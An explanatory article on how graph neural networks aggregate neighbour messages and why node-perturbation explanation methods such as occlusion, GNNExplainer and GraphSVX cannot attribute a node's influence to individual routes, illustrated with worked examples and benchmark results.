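# Node-perturbation explanations of graph neural networks and the problem of separating contributions from several neighbours

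## How a graph neural network combines its neighbours

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of objects and the connections between them. Chemists apply them to molecules, with atoms as the objects and bonds as the connections. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (Jespersen, 2026) lists several systems that use graph neural networks, including the protein-structure system AlphaFold, the weather model GraphCast and the travel-time estimates in Google Maps.

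A graph neural network's output is often a label for one object, such as the research field of a paper or a warning that a bank account looks fraudulent. The label does not show what it is based on. A common way to find out is node perturbation, in which an analyst alters or removes one object in the graph and records how the output changes, giving one score per object. But an object's information may reach the prediction through several neighbours at once, and whether a single score can separate those contributions depends on how the network combines neighbours.

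### Nodes, edges and features

A graph consists of nodes connected by edges. Each node has a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. Cora, a standard test case, is a graph of 2,708 scientific papers with 5,429 citation links between them. Each paper has 1,433 features that record which words it uses, and it belongs to one of seven classes. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) describes a network that was given the labels of only 20 papers per class and predicted the rest from the papers' words and links.

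The target node is the node whose prediction someone wants to explain. Any node with an edge into the target is a one-hop neighbour, and a neighbour of that neighbour is up to two hops away. If an edge has a direction, information moves only one way along it. Kipf and Welling treat citations as running both ways, so two linked papers are one-hop neighbours of each other.

### One layer in three steps

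Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit a single scheme, which they called message passing. A network consists of layers, and in each layer every node replaces its current list of numbers, its state, with a new one:

$$m_v = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w, e_{vw}), \qquad h_v' = U(h_v, m_v)$$

Here $h_v$ is the state of node $v$, which starts as its feature vector. $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{vw}$ holds any features of the edge between $v$ and $w$. The function $M$ produces a message from each neighbour, and the sum combines these messages into $m_v$. The function $U$ then computes the new state of $v$ from its old state and $m_v$. Training sets the parameters of $M$ and $U$.

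Suppose a target node t has a single feature with the value 1, and two neighbours, a with the value 2 and b with the value 6. Each neighbour's message is its value times a learned weight of 0.5, so the messages are 1 and 3, and their sum is 4. If the update adds t's own value and turns any negative result into zero (a common step known as ReLU), the new state of t is 5, which is not enough to recover the two separate messages.

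The network applies these steps to all nodes at the same time, with the same functions. So when it updates t using the values of a and b, it also updates a and b using the old value of t.

### How sum, mean and attention weight the neighbours

Aggregation can use a sum or any other function that gives the same result whatever the order of the neighbours, because a graph does not order them. Three architectures are the standard examples.

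The Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, adds up the neighbours' states with equal weight. It then adds the node's own state multiplied by $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a fixed or learned number, and passes the total through a small neural network.

When updating node $v$, the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling multiplies the state of each neighbour $w$ by $1/\sqrt{d_v d_w}$, where $d$ is a node's number of neighbours plus one for the node itself. Xu and colleagues describe GCN as taking the mean over a node and its neighbours. This is exact only when the node and its neighbours all have the same number of neighbours. Otherwise, a neighbour with more connections gets a smaller weight.

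In the graph attention network (GAT), the weights depend on the features as well. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, compute a score $e_{vw}$ from the states at both ends of the edge and convert the scores into weights with a softmax,

$$\alpha_{vw} = \frac{\exp(e_{vw})}{\sum_{k}\exp(e_{vk})},$$

where $k$ runs over the neighbours of $v$ and $v$ itself. The weights are positive and add up to one. In practice several such attention computations run side by side, and the layer joins or averages their results.

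The small example shows how much the rules differ. The values of t, a and b are still 1, 2 and 6, every learned multiplier is 1, and the later processing is left out. In the whole graph, a has two neighbours and b has eleven. For GAT, the assumed scores are 0 for t and b and 0.69 for a.

| Rule | Weight on t | Weight on a | Weight on b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (GIN with ε = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
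| Plain mean | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3 |
| GCN | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2 |
| Attention (GAT) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2.75 |

Node b supplies two thirds of the result under the sum and the mean but only half under GCN, although its features are the same in all three cases. A neighbour's contribution therefore depends on the model as well as on the neighbour itself.

The rules also discard different information. If t had four neighbours with the values 2, 2, 6 and 6 instead of two with 2 and 6, the mean would still be 4, but the sum would rise from 8 to 16. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that a sum can preserve the full collection of neighbour states, a mean preserves only their proportions, and a maximum ignores repetitions.

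*Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) is a survey that organises more than 200 architectures. It separates the information that nodes send from the routes it takes and the weights applied to it. In GCN and GIN, the graph alone determines the weight on each edge, so changing a neighbour's features changes only the information it sends. In GAT, changing those features also changes the weight.

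All three architectures also let a node keep some of its own state. GCN adds a self-loop, an edge from the node to itself, and GAT equivalently counts the node among its own neighbours. GIN's term $1+\epsilon$ has the same effect without an extra edge. Jespersen notes that repeated aggregation without self-loops can erase a node's own identity. Self-loops also affect how a signal is traced, because they let information stay at a node during one layer and move on in the next.

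### Unrolling two layers

One layer brings in information from only the one-hop neighbours. A second layer repeats the procedure on the new states, which already include information from the neighbours' own neighbours. After $k$ layers, a node's state can therefore depend on everything within $k$ hops. Kipf and Welling used two layers in most of their experiments.

A new example graph has four nodes in a square. A source node s, whose features supply the signal of interest, has edges to a and b, which both have edges to the target t. There is no edge between s and t, so the signal can reach t only through a relay, a node that passes it on. Both a and b can act as relays. Every edge runs both ways, and every node has a self-loop.

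To see what the network computes for t, it helps to draw each node once per layer. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, define this drawing, the computation graph, as a graph whose edges run only from one layer to the next, and which keeps only the copies that can still affect the target. For two layers on the square, it looks as follows:

- The input level has a copy of all four nodes, holding their features.
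- After the first layer come copies of a, b and t. The copy of a receives from s, t and a itself; the copy of b receives from s, t and b itself; the copy of t receives from a, b and t itself.
- After the second layer only t remains, and it receives from a, b and t.

Each connection in this drawing is a layer edge, meaning one edge of the input graph as used in one layer. There are twelve layer edges, including self-loops. The edge from a to t appears once in each of the two layers. In the first layer it carries a's own features, and in the second it carries what a aggregated in the first.

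A walk is a sequence of nodes, one per level, along which a signal travels from the input to the output. (Some papers call it a message flow, and He and colleagues call it a path.) This network has two walks from s to t, s–a–t and s–b–t. Here, a path is a route in the input graph that visits no node twice. With two layers, the walks from s to t are the same as the paths. A third layer gives the signal one extra step, during which it can stay at s, at the middle node (a or b) or at t, so there are three walks along each path.

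With more layers the walks multiply quickly:

| Layers | Nodes in the graph | Layer edges | Walks ending at t | Walks from s to t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 24 | 27 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 36 | 81 | 20 |
| 10 | 4 | 108 | 59,049 | 14,762 |

In the square, every node receives from itself and its two neighbours, so each further layer triples the number of walks that end at t, even though the graph still has four nodes and two paths from s to t. He et al. describe the number of routes through the computation graph as exponential in the number of layers. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) starts from an even larger set, all $M^{L+1}$ sequences for $M$ nodes and $L$ layers, including sequences that carry nothing because they jump between nodes with no edge between them. The number of walks does not always grow with depth. For example,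 a one-way chain of nodes without self-loops never has more than one walk from a given source to the target.

With four or more layers, some walks can't be clearly attributed to a single relay. For example, the walk s–a–s–b–t goes from s to a, returns to s, and then reaches the target t through b.

The walks matter because the signal from a source is the sum of what travels along them. In GCN each node of the square has two neighbours plus itself, so every weight is 1/3. Leave out ReLU and set the learned multipliers to 1 again. In the two-layer network, the feature of s then arrives at t multiplied by 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 through a and by another 1/9 through b, or 2/9 in all. He and colleagues write the general rule with derivatives, for a network without nonlinear steps. In a shorter notation it reads:

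$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_s} = \sum_{\text{walks } s \to t} g_L \cdots g_2 \, g_1$$

The left side is the sensitivity of the output $z_t$ to the source's features. On the right, $g_\ell$ is the sensitivity of the state a walk reaches in layer $\ell$ to the state it left in the previous layer. The sum runs over all walks from s to t, and each walk contributes the product of its $L$ factors. ReLU complicates this sum because whether a unit passes a signal depends on its other inputs.

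### Three questions about one prediction

Here, an explanation concerns one output of a trained network. He and colleagues call such explanations post hoc, because the network stays as it is, and instance-based, because each prediction gets its own explanation. An explanation usually assigns scores to parts of the graph, and the choice of parts depends on what the analyst wants to know.

Node perturbation ranks nodes by how much they matter. It uses either feature masking, which replaces a node's features with a neutral value and leaves the graph's structure unchanged, or node deletion, which removes the node and all its edges.

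One can also ask which edges matter. A score can apply to an edge of the input graph across all layers, or to an edge in a single layer. Even a single-layer score does not isolate one source. In the two-layer square, the second-layer edge from a to t carries three walks, which begin at s, at a and at t itself.

The remaining question is which route the signal took from a given source to the target. An answer has to name the source and the relays in order, as a walk or as a path that groups many walks together. *Towards Fine-Grained Explainability for Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "what" is salient to a prediction from "how" it affects the prediction. The paper illustrates this with an academic graph whose nodes are authors, papers and conferences. A network classifies the research area of one author, a₁, as AI, and an explanation method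 picks out another author, a₂, as the reason.

Two paths lead from a₂ to a₁. One runs through a third author, a₃, who wrote one paper with a₂ and another with a₁. The other runs through a conference at which a₂ and a₁ each published a paper. Both paths are four edges long, so a four-layer network can use either or both. Li and colleagues offer this case as an illustration and assume, without running an experiment, that the network carries information along both paths.

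The two routes give different reasons for the same label. The classification rests on who works with whom if the signal came through a₃, and on where people publish if it came through the conference. A reader who knows that the conference accepts papers from many fields might reasonably discount the second reason. Naming a₂ is correct in both cases, so it doesn't show which route the signal took. Masking a₂ doesn't show this either, because it disturbs the influence along both paths at once, as Li and colleagues point out in motivating their route-based method, xPath.

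## What happens when a node's features are masked

To mask a node such as a₂, an analyst replaces its features with a chosen baseline value, reruns the trained network with the same parameters, and records how much the target's output changes. Repeating this for each node near the target gives a ranking of the nodes by the size of that change. Researchers have built several explanation methods on this procedure since 2019. The methods differ in how many nodes they perturb at once and whether a perturbed node stays in the graph.

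### One node at a time

The simplest version, single-node occlusion, masks one node per run. Let $X$ hold the features of all nodes, and let $A$, the adjacency matrix, record which nodes share an edge. If $f_t(X, A)$ is the network's output for the target t, the leave-one-out score of node $v$ is

$$\Delta_v = f_t(X, A) - f_t(X_{v \to b}, A)$$

where $X_{v \to b}$ is the same feature matrix with the baseline value $b$ in the row of node $v$. The output is usually the score of the class that the network predicted. A positive $\Delta_v$ then means that the node's features supported the prediction more than the baseline value would have. For a $k$-layer network, the analyst needs one run for the intact graph and one for each node within $k$ hops of the target.

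Take the two-layer GCN on the square again, in which s reaches t through a and b, every weight is 1/3 and there is no ReLU. Let the features be 27 for s, 9 for a, and 18 for both b and t. Two walks to t begin at each of s, a and b, and three begin at t itself, so the output is (2·27 + 2·9 + 2·18 + 3·18)/9 = 18. The scores depend heavily on the baseline:

| Masked node | Its feature | Score with baseline 0 | Score with the mean, 18, as baseline |
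|---|---|---|---|
| s | 27 | 6 | 2 |
| a | 9 | 2 | −2 |
| b | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| t | 18 | 6 | 0 |

In the same network, b accounts for 4 of the 18 units of output when the baseline is zero, but for none of them when the baseline is the mean, because b's feature happens to equal the mean.

The values used to mask a node's features can affect its score. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) uses a benchmark graph of 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected. An infected node has the features [1, 0] and a healthy one [0, 1], so the average is [0.05, 0.95], almost the same as a healthy node. One label applies to nodes that no infection can reach within two steps, and predicting it correctly depends on all the nodes in range being healthy. Replacing the features of any of these healthy nodes with the average would hardly change them, so all of the nodes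 would score close to zero. Zeros are not obviously better, since [0, 0] describes a node that is neither infected nor healthy, which does not occur in the training data.

### Masking a node and deleting it

*Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers* (Anakok, Barbillon and colleagues, 2025) reviews explanation methods and distinguishes changes to node features from changes to the graph's structure. These two kinds of change can give a relay node very different scores.

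In the square, masking a with zero removes only the two walks that begin at a, and the output falls from 18 to 16. Node a still receives the message from s and forwards it to t. Deleting a also removes the walk from s through a to t and the walk from t to a and back. If all other weights stay at 1/3, the output falls to 11, though an actual GCN would also recompute its weights because s and t would each have one neighbour fewer. With the weights fixed, a scores 2 under feature masking and 7 under node deletion. The difference of 5 is what a relayed, 3 from s and 2 from t. The source s scores 6 either way because it relays nothing to t in a two-layer network.

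Feature masking measures how much a node's own information matters, while node deletion also captures the effect of the signals it relays. Deletion scores therefore overlap. The scores for s, a and b are 6, 7 and 9, which add up to 22 although the whole output is 18, because deletion counts the signal from s under both s and the node that relays it.

However, a masked relay doesn't always forward messages unchanged. In a network with ReLU, masking node a can also block the signal from node s, or let it through when it was blocked before.

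### Masking random groups of nodes

Masking nodes one at a time can miss a node that matters only in combination with others. In *PGM-Explainer*, Vu and Thai (2020) built a dataset to show this. It contains many copies of a motif, a small pattern of connected nodes, and the network has to predict each node's role in its motif. For some nodes, no single neighbour is enough to determine the role.

Vu and Thai's method, PGM-Explainer, perturbs many nodes at once. In each run, it masks each node within reach of the target with a fixed probability, replacing the node's features with the mean feature vector and leaving all edges in place. For each node, it records whether the run masked it and whether the network's prediction for that same node changed significantly. In the node-classification experiments, Vu and Thai used between 800 and 4,000 runs per dataset.

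The method then narrows down the candidates with statistical tests on pairs of nodes and fits a Bayesian network to the remaining columns of the table. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which arrows mark statistical dependence, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. The method searches for a network using a criterion that rewards fit and penalises complexity. In Vu and Thai's illustration, the probability that node E has the predicted role is 47.2% when nothing is known about its surroundings, and 65.8% given the prediction for node A and whether the method masked A in that run.

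This is more informative than a list of scores, but the arrows do not show the paths that messages take. If masking one node changes the predictions for two others, the bits of those two become correlated even if no message passes between them. Vu and Thai prove that the nodes their tests select include the target's Markov blanket, which is the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about the target. The proof assumes that some Bayesian network represents the dependences in the data exactly, and it concerns those dependences, not the messages inside the graph neural network.

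PGM-Explainer reached an accuracy of 0.953 on the dataset built around joint effects, compared with 0.612 for GNNExplainer and 0.741 for a version of SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Accuracy here means agreement with the planted motif. This standard is imperfect because, as Vu and Thai observed, the network could recognise a node's role on some of their datasets without using the whole motif.

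### Fitting a simple model to the perturbed copies

The results of many random perturbations can also train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the network near one input. If $z_i$ is 1 when element $i$ is present and 0 when it is absent, a linear surrogate has the form $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$. The analyst chooses the coefficients to minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi_z \, \big(g(z) - f_t(z)\big)^2$$

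where $f_t(z)$ is the network's output for the perturbed copy and $\pi_z$ is the weight of that copy in the fit. The coefficient $\phi_i$ serves as the score of element $i$.

Ji, Wang and Wu (2020) apply this idea to graphs in *Perturb More, Trap More*. Their method, TraP2, randomly adds or removes edges and multiplies features by zero or a random number. It then fits a surrogate model on the perturbed copies, giving more weight to those that resemble the original. The surrogate has a separate parameter for each feature of each node. They also recommend leaving the target's own edges unchanged in some graphs. If a target has only one neighbour, random deletions would often disconnect it from the rest of the graph, and the surrogate would underestimate that neighbour's contribution.

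Duval and Malliaros (2021), in *GraphSVX*, choose the weights $\pi_z$ so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. For $n$ elements, the Shapley value of element $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(\mathrm{val}(S \cup \{i\}) - \mathrm{val}(S)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{val}(S)$ is the output, measured from the average prediction, when only the elements in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. A leave-one-out score uses only the last step, in which everything else is already present. The two agree for feature masking in the linear square, but they can differ when the effect of one node depends on another.

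In GraphSVX, the elements are the target node's features and the other nodes in its neighbourhood. An absent feature takes its average value over the dataset, and an absent node loses all its edges, which amounts to deleting it.

Deletion can disconnect distant nodes from the target. If s is present while a and b are absent, s appears to contribute nothing. Duval and Malliaros solve this by restoring one shortest path and giving the relays on it average features, so that they pass on the signal from s without adding their own. But the square has two shortest paths. If the weights stay at 1/3, restoring only one path brings back 3 of the 6 units that s supplies in the full graph, and nothing in the network's behaviour determines whether that path should run through a or b.

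Computing exact Shapley values for $B$ features and $D$ nodes would take up to $2^{B+D}$ runs. GraphSVX reduces this to $2^B + 2^D$ by considering features and nodes separately. It then samples from these combinations, starting with those that include almost all elements or almost none. The proof that the coefficients equal Shapley values assumes that the model is linear and the features are independent, neither of which is exactly true for a trained graph neural network.

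Duval and Malliaros tested GraphSVX on the citation graphs Cora and PubMed by adding irrelevant nodes and retraining the network. GraphSVX included almost none of these nodes in its explanations, and GNNExplainer did nearly as well. The test shows whether a method includes irrelevant nodes, but not whether it ranks the useful ones correctly.

### GNNExplainer's edge mask and feature mask

GNNExplainer is older than the methods above, and Duval and Malliaros describe it as the first explanation method designed specifically for graph neural networks. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for a small subgraph $G_S$ with features $X_S$ that preserves as much information about the prediction as possible. Their objective is to maximise the mutual information

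$$MI\big(Y, (G_S, X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$$

where $Y$ is the predicted label and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Since the trained network is fixed, $H(Y)$ is constant, and the task is to find a subgraph that leaves the network as certain as possible. There are far too many subgraphs to try them all. GNNExplainer instead learns a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1, by gradient descent, with penalties that keep the mask small and push its entries towards 0 or 1.

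The edge mask multiplies the entries of the adjacency matrix. An edge with a mask value of 0.2 carries a weakened message. At the end, the method drops all edges with values below a threshold. The mask has one entry for each edge of the input graph, so the edge from a to t gets the same value in every layer.

The feature mask $F$ works differently. It replaces the features $X_S$ by

$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F$$

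where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry and $Z$ is a random draw from the feature values in the data. An entry of 1 in $F$ keeps a feature and an entry of 0 swaps in the random draw. Ying and colleagues avoid zeros as the baseline because an important feature may already have a value near zero, and masking it would then change nothing.

All nodes share the same feature mask $F$. On Cora, it would have 1,433 entries, one for each word. The mask can therefore identify a word that matters across the neighbourhood, but not the neighbour in which it matters. Ji and colleagues criticise this limitation, and TraP2 addresses it by giving each node separate parameters. In GNNExplainer, only the edge mask can distinguish one neighbour from another.

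| Method | What it perturbs | How it computes scores | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-node occlusion | The features of one node per run | Change in output | One score per node |
| PGM-Explainer | The features of random groups of nodes | Dependence tests over many runs | A Bayesian network over nodes |
| TraP2 | Random edges and features | Weighted fit of a surrogate | Scores for features of individual nodes |
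| GraphSVX | The target's features, and other nodes by deletion | Weighted linear fit | Approximate Shapley values for nodes and target features |
| GNNExplainer | All edges and features, by degrees | Gradient descent on masks | A subgraph and a set of features |

### How the older methods fare in recent comparisons

Kosan, Pahwa and colleagues (2023) compared perturbation-based explainers in *GNNX-BENCH*, mostly by checking whether the selected subgraph alone led to the original prediction. No method was best on every dataset, but GNNExplainer still ranked among the best, and they recommended either it or a newer method, RCExplainer. They also found that all the methods' explanations became unstable when the data contained noise.

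More recent evidence is less favourable. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, evaluated eight explainers on ten tasks and produced about two million explanations. Their main measure of faithfulness, pertinence, follows the explainer's ranking and removes edges, or substitutes features from a reference example with a different prediction, one at a time. It then counts the share of steps at which the output drops further than it does under a random order. A random ranking should score about 0.5. These are the averages for node-level tasks:

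| Explainer | Features, classification | Edges, classification | Features, regression | Edges, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

GraphMask learns which edges the network does not need. Input×Gradient multiplies each feature by the derivative of the output with respect to that feature, and Integrated Gradients averages these derivatives between a baseline and the actual input. In the linear square, Input×Gradient gives s a score of 27 × 2/9 = 6, which equals its leave-one-out score with a baseline of zero. Input×Gradient does not need a separate run for each node, and on node classification it took about 0.01 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.87 for GNNExplainer.

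GNNExplainer's 0.90 for features is a good result, but it measures how well the method ranks features, not whether it finds the right neighbours. For this test, Nerini and colleagues take each feature's highest score at any neighbour and then change that feature at all the neighbours together. The edge scores bear more directly on which neighbours matter, and there GNNExplainer is close to 0.5. The measure counts ties as failures, which lowers scores, so GNNExplainer's edge rankings could still be better than chance.

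Nerini and colleagues attribute the weak results of GNNExplainer and GraphMask to their reliance on random perturbations without access to the model's internals. That is doubtful for GNNExplainer, which starts from random masks but improves them with gradients computed through the model. Its size penalties or its use of a single value per edge across all layers could matter just as much, and the benchmark doesn't separate these causes.

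PGM-Explainer, TraP2 and GraphSVX are not among the eight. Nerini and colleagues considered only explainers that score both features and edges and can handle both regression and classification. Anakok and colleagues faced a similar mismatch when studying how land use and climate affect plant-pollinator networks. They needed feature scores for a continuous output, while most perturbation methods explain classifications by identifying nodes or subgraphs. They used mainly gradient methods and only one perturbation method. The case against the older node-based methods is therefore partly that they no longer fit the tasks, and how their accuracy compares with that of Input×Gradient is still largely unknown.

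### When one node serves several targets

All the scores so far concern a single target. Analysts who need explanations for thousands of predictions would like to compute them together, and Llorente, Boal and colleagues (2026) describe the problem with doing so in *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*. If node 1 is a neighbour of both node 2 and node 3, masking it changes both of their predictions at once. If the output for node 2 falls by 0.4 and the output for node 3 by 0.1, a score based on the total change is 0.5. The score would be the same if the two figures were swapped, so the analyst can't tell from it how much each prediction changed.

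Gradient methods have the same problem. When software computes the derivatives for both targets in one pass, the contributions from node 2 and node 3 add up at node 1.

Llorente and colleagues avoid this by processing targets together only if they have no neighbours in common. They divide the graph into clusters, cutting as few edges as they can, and then copy the missing neighbours back in at the borders. They can then explain one node from each cluster at the same time, which takes 4 rounds instead of 9 in their small example. They estimate that the procedure saves time only if the number of clusters exceeds $1 + r/m$, where $m$ is the number of edges in the original graph and $r$ the number added by copying. The copies also need extra memory. Restoring only some of the missing edges reduces this but makes the explanations less exact.

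Perturbation methods can separate the effects on different nodes more easily, a point Llorente and colleagues acknowledge but don't develop. One run of the network on the masked graph gives a separate output for every node, so an analyst can record the change of 0.4 for node 2 and the change of 0.1 for node 3 in different columns. PGM-Explainer's table does this, so Vu and Thai can explain many targets from the same set of runs. The effects of the two routes from s to t can't be recorded separately in this way, because the network produces only one output for t.

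## Why one score per node cannot identify the route

Node perturbation gives each node a single score, which is the sum of its contributions along all routes to the target. A short calculation for linear networks shows that further feature masking, however extensive, cannot recover the contribution of each route.

### The output as a sum over walks

Take a network that sums its neighbours' messages and has no nonlinear steps or constant terms. The walk rule of He and colleagues then gives the whole output at the target. If each node has a single feature, it is

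$$z_t = \sum_u C_u\, x_u, \qquad C_u = \sum_{w:\, u \to t} c_w$$

where $x_u$ is the feature of source $u$, and $c_w$ is the product of the weights along the walk $w$.

With the baseline value $b$, the leave-one-out score of $u$ is therefore

$$\Delta_u = C_u\,(x_u - b).$$

The score depends on the individual products $c_w$ only through their sum $C_u$, so a source with two walks of weight 2 and 3 gets the same score as a source with the same feature and one walk of weight 5. A different baseline rescales the score but leaves $C_u$ unchanged. When nodes have many features, masking one feature at a time doesn't separate the walks either, because each feature's coefficient is also a sum over all the walks.

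Masking several sources together only adds up their separate scores. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, use a quantity that captures whatever a joint masking adds beyond this, the Möbius interaction. For two nodes $i$ and $j$ it is

$$m(\{i,j\}) = \nu(\{i,j\}) - \nu(\{i\}) - \nu(\{j\}) + \nu(\varnothing)$$

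where $\nu(T)$ is the output when the nodes in $T$ keep their features and all other nodes have the baseline value. Larger groups have similar formulas. Together, the interactions form a complete record, from which one can reconstruct the output for every combination of masked nodes. In a linear network, every interaction between two or more nodes is zero. An analyst who ran all $2^n$ combinations of $n$ nodes would learn nothing about the routes that the $n$ single maskings had not already shown.

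Real networks are rarely linear. He and colleagues extend their analysis to ReLU networks on average by assuming that each unit is active with the same probability and independently of the others. This assumption is strong because neighbouring nodes share many of their inputs. But a negative result doesn't need it, because if a method can't separate routes in a linear network, nobody can rely on it to separate them in general.

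### Two models with the same scores and opposite routes

Suppose two sources, p and q, each have edges to two relays, a and b, and both relays have an edge to the target t. All edges are directed. The network has two layers, sums its messages and has no self-loops. The features of p and q are both 1.

The edges from sources to relays come in two types, and the network learns one multiplier for each type. The edges p–a and q–b belong to one type, and p–b and q–a to the other. Model 1 has learned the multipliers 3 and 1, and model 2 has learned 1 and 3. The edges into t have weight 1 in both models, so each walk contributes the following amount:

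| Walk | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| p–a–t | 3 | 1 |
| p–b–t | 1 | 3 |
| q–a–t | 1 | 3 |
| q–b–t | 3 | 1 |
| Output at t | 8 | 8 |

Most of p's signal goes through a in model 1 and through b in model 2. Masking either p or q with zero lowers the output by 4 in both models. Masking the features of relay a or b does not change the output, because those features reach t after one layer and t has no self-loop to keep them for the next.

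Both models compute $4x_p + 4x_q$ at the target t, so every method that changes features and records the output at t, including random group masking and Shapley values over features, gives identical results for both. Input×Gradient also gives p and q a score of 4 in each model.

The two models would still agree for all values of p and q if both relays applied ReLU, or any other nonlinear step, to what they receive. This is because model 2 is model 1 with a and b exchanged, and t treats its two relays alike.

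Routes from one source can differ in trained networks too. Li and colleagues used xPath, which blocks one route at a time, on a three-layer network that sorts papers by topic. A route's score is +1 if blocking it changes the predicted label and −1 if it doesn't, plus the drop in the original label's probability. Paper 3953 influenced the prediction for paper 2177 through a shared author, with a score of 1.04, and through a shared subject, with a score of −1.00. Blocking the author route therefore changed the label but lowered the original label's probability by only 0.04, which suggests that the classification was close. Blocking the subject route had almost no effect, but a single score for paper 3953 would have combined the effects of both routes.

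In some architectures, feature masking can separate different types of route. A meta-path is a sequence of node types, such as author–paper–author, and some networks use a separate view of the graph for each meta-path. *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?* (2026) adapts PGM-Explainer to this design by perturbing a node's features in each view independently, which gives the node one score per view. An author node could then get separate scores for its influence through co-authors and through conferences. Two routes of the same type, such as routes through two different co-authors, would still share a score.

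### Masking a source and deleting a relay together

Deleting a lowers the output by 4 in both models, and so does deleting b. These figures are totals as well, but they add up the signals from different sources at one relay. If $x$ stands for what p sends through a, the single perturbations leave the following picture:

| | Through a | Through b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From p | $x$ | $4-x$ | 4 |
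| From q | $4-x$ | $x$ | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The totals are consistent with any value of $x$, including a negative one. With $m$ sources and $n$ relays, all connected in this way, there are $mn$ routes, but the single perturbations give only $m+n-1$ independent totals. This leaves $(m-1)(n-1)$ values undetermined. For 10 sources and 5 relays, 36 of the 50 values are undetermined.

Combining the two kinds of perturbation solves the problem in this example:

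| Perturbation | Output of model 1 | Output of model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| Mask p | 4 | 4 |
| Delete a | 4 | 4 |
| Mask p and delete a | 3 | 1 |

In model 1, masking p costs 4 while a is present, but only 1 once a is gone. The difference of 3 is what p sent through a. In model 2, masking p costs 4 with a present and 3 without it, so p sent only 1 through a. In one line, the calculation is

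$$8 - 4 - 4 + 3 = 3 \ \text{ in model 1}, \qquad 8 - 4 - 4 + 1 = 1 \ \text{ in model 2}.$$

This is the Möbius interaction formula for two elements, except that one element is now the presence of a relay. For the features of p and q, the same formula gives 8 − 4 − 4 + 0 = 0 in both models.

He and colleagues prove that, in a linear network, the effects of removing several edges within one layer add up. Masking p has the same effect as removing its edges in the first layer, while deleting a removes the edge from a to t in the second. The walk p–a–t uses an edge from each group, so the two effects overlap by the amount that walk contributes.

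All the weights here are fixed, so deleting a is unambiguous. Removing its edges from the graph gives the same output as setting the messages on them to zero. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) shows that these two interventions coincide when a network adds up messages with weights that do not depend on which edges are present. They can differ in a GCN or GAT, where removing one edge may change the weights on the others.

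### More layers and repeated nodes

In a two-layer network, a source and one relay determine a walk. With $L$ layers, a walk can pass through up to $L-1$ relays, and isolating a source together with $L-1$ relays by the same method takes $2^L$ runs, which is 8 for three layers and 1,024 for ten.

Even running the model with every combination of nodes deleted may not isolate a single walk. Deleting a node removes it from every layer, so the runs cannot separate walks that pass through the same relays in a different order. Suppose a source s has edges to two relays, a and c, which have edges to each other and to t. In a three-layer network without self-loops, the eight runs that keep or delete s, a and c give only the combined contribution of s–a–c–t and s–c–a–t.

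Walks that visit a node more than once cause further trouble. In the square from earlier, with its two-way edges and self-loops, the walks from s to t divide as follows:

| Layers | Walks from s to t | Through a only | Through b only | Through both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 14,762 | 1,681 | 1,681 | 11,400 |

In the linear GCN on this square, all walks of the same length have the same weight, so with ten layers, 77% of the signal from s passes through both relays, a and b. Deleting either relay alone would stop 89% of the signal. The analyst can say how much went through a rather than b only after choosing a rule for assigning the shared walks. Li and colleagues' rule, for example, assigns s–a–s–b–t to the path through b because it ends with s–b–t.

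A list of the edges a signal used doesn't always identify its route either. In *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) distinguish a walk from a bag of edges, which records how often the signal used each edge but not in what order. With three layers on the square, the signal from t can stay at t for one step, then go to a and back (t–t–a–t), or it can go to a and back, then stay at t (t–a–t–t). Both walks use the same three edges, but the message from a to t belongs to the last layer in the first walk and to the middle layer in the second.

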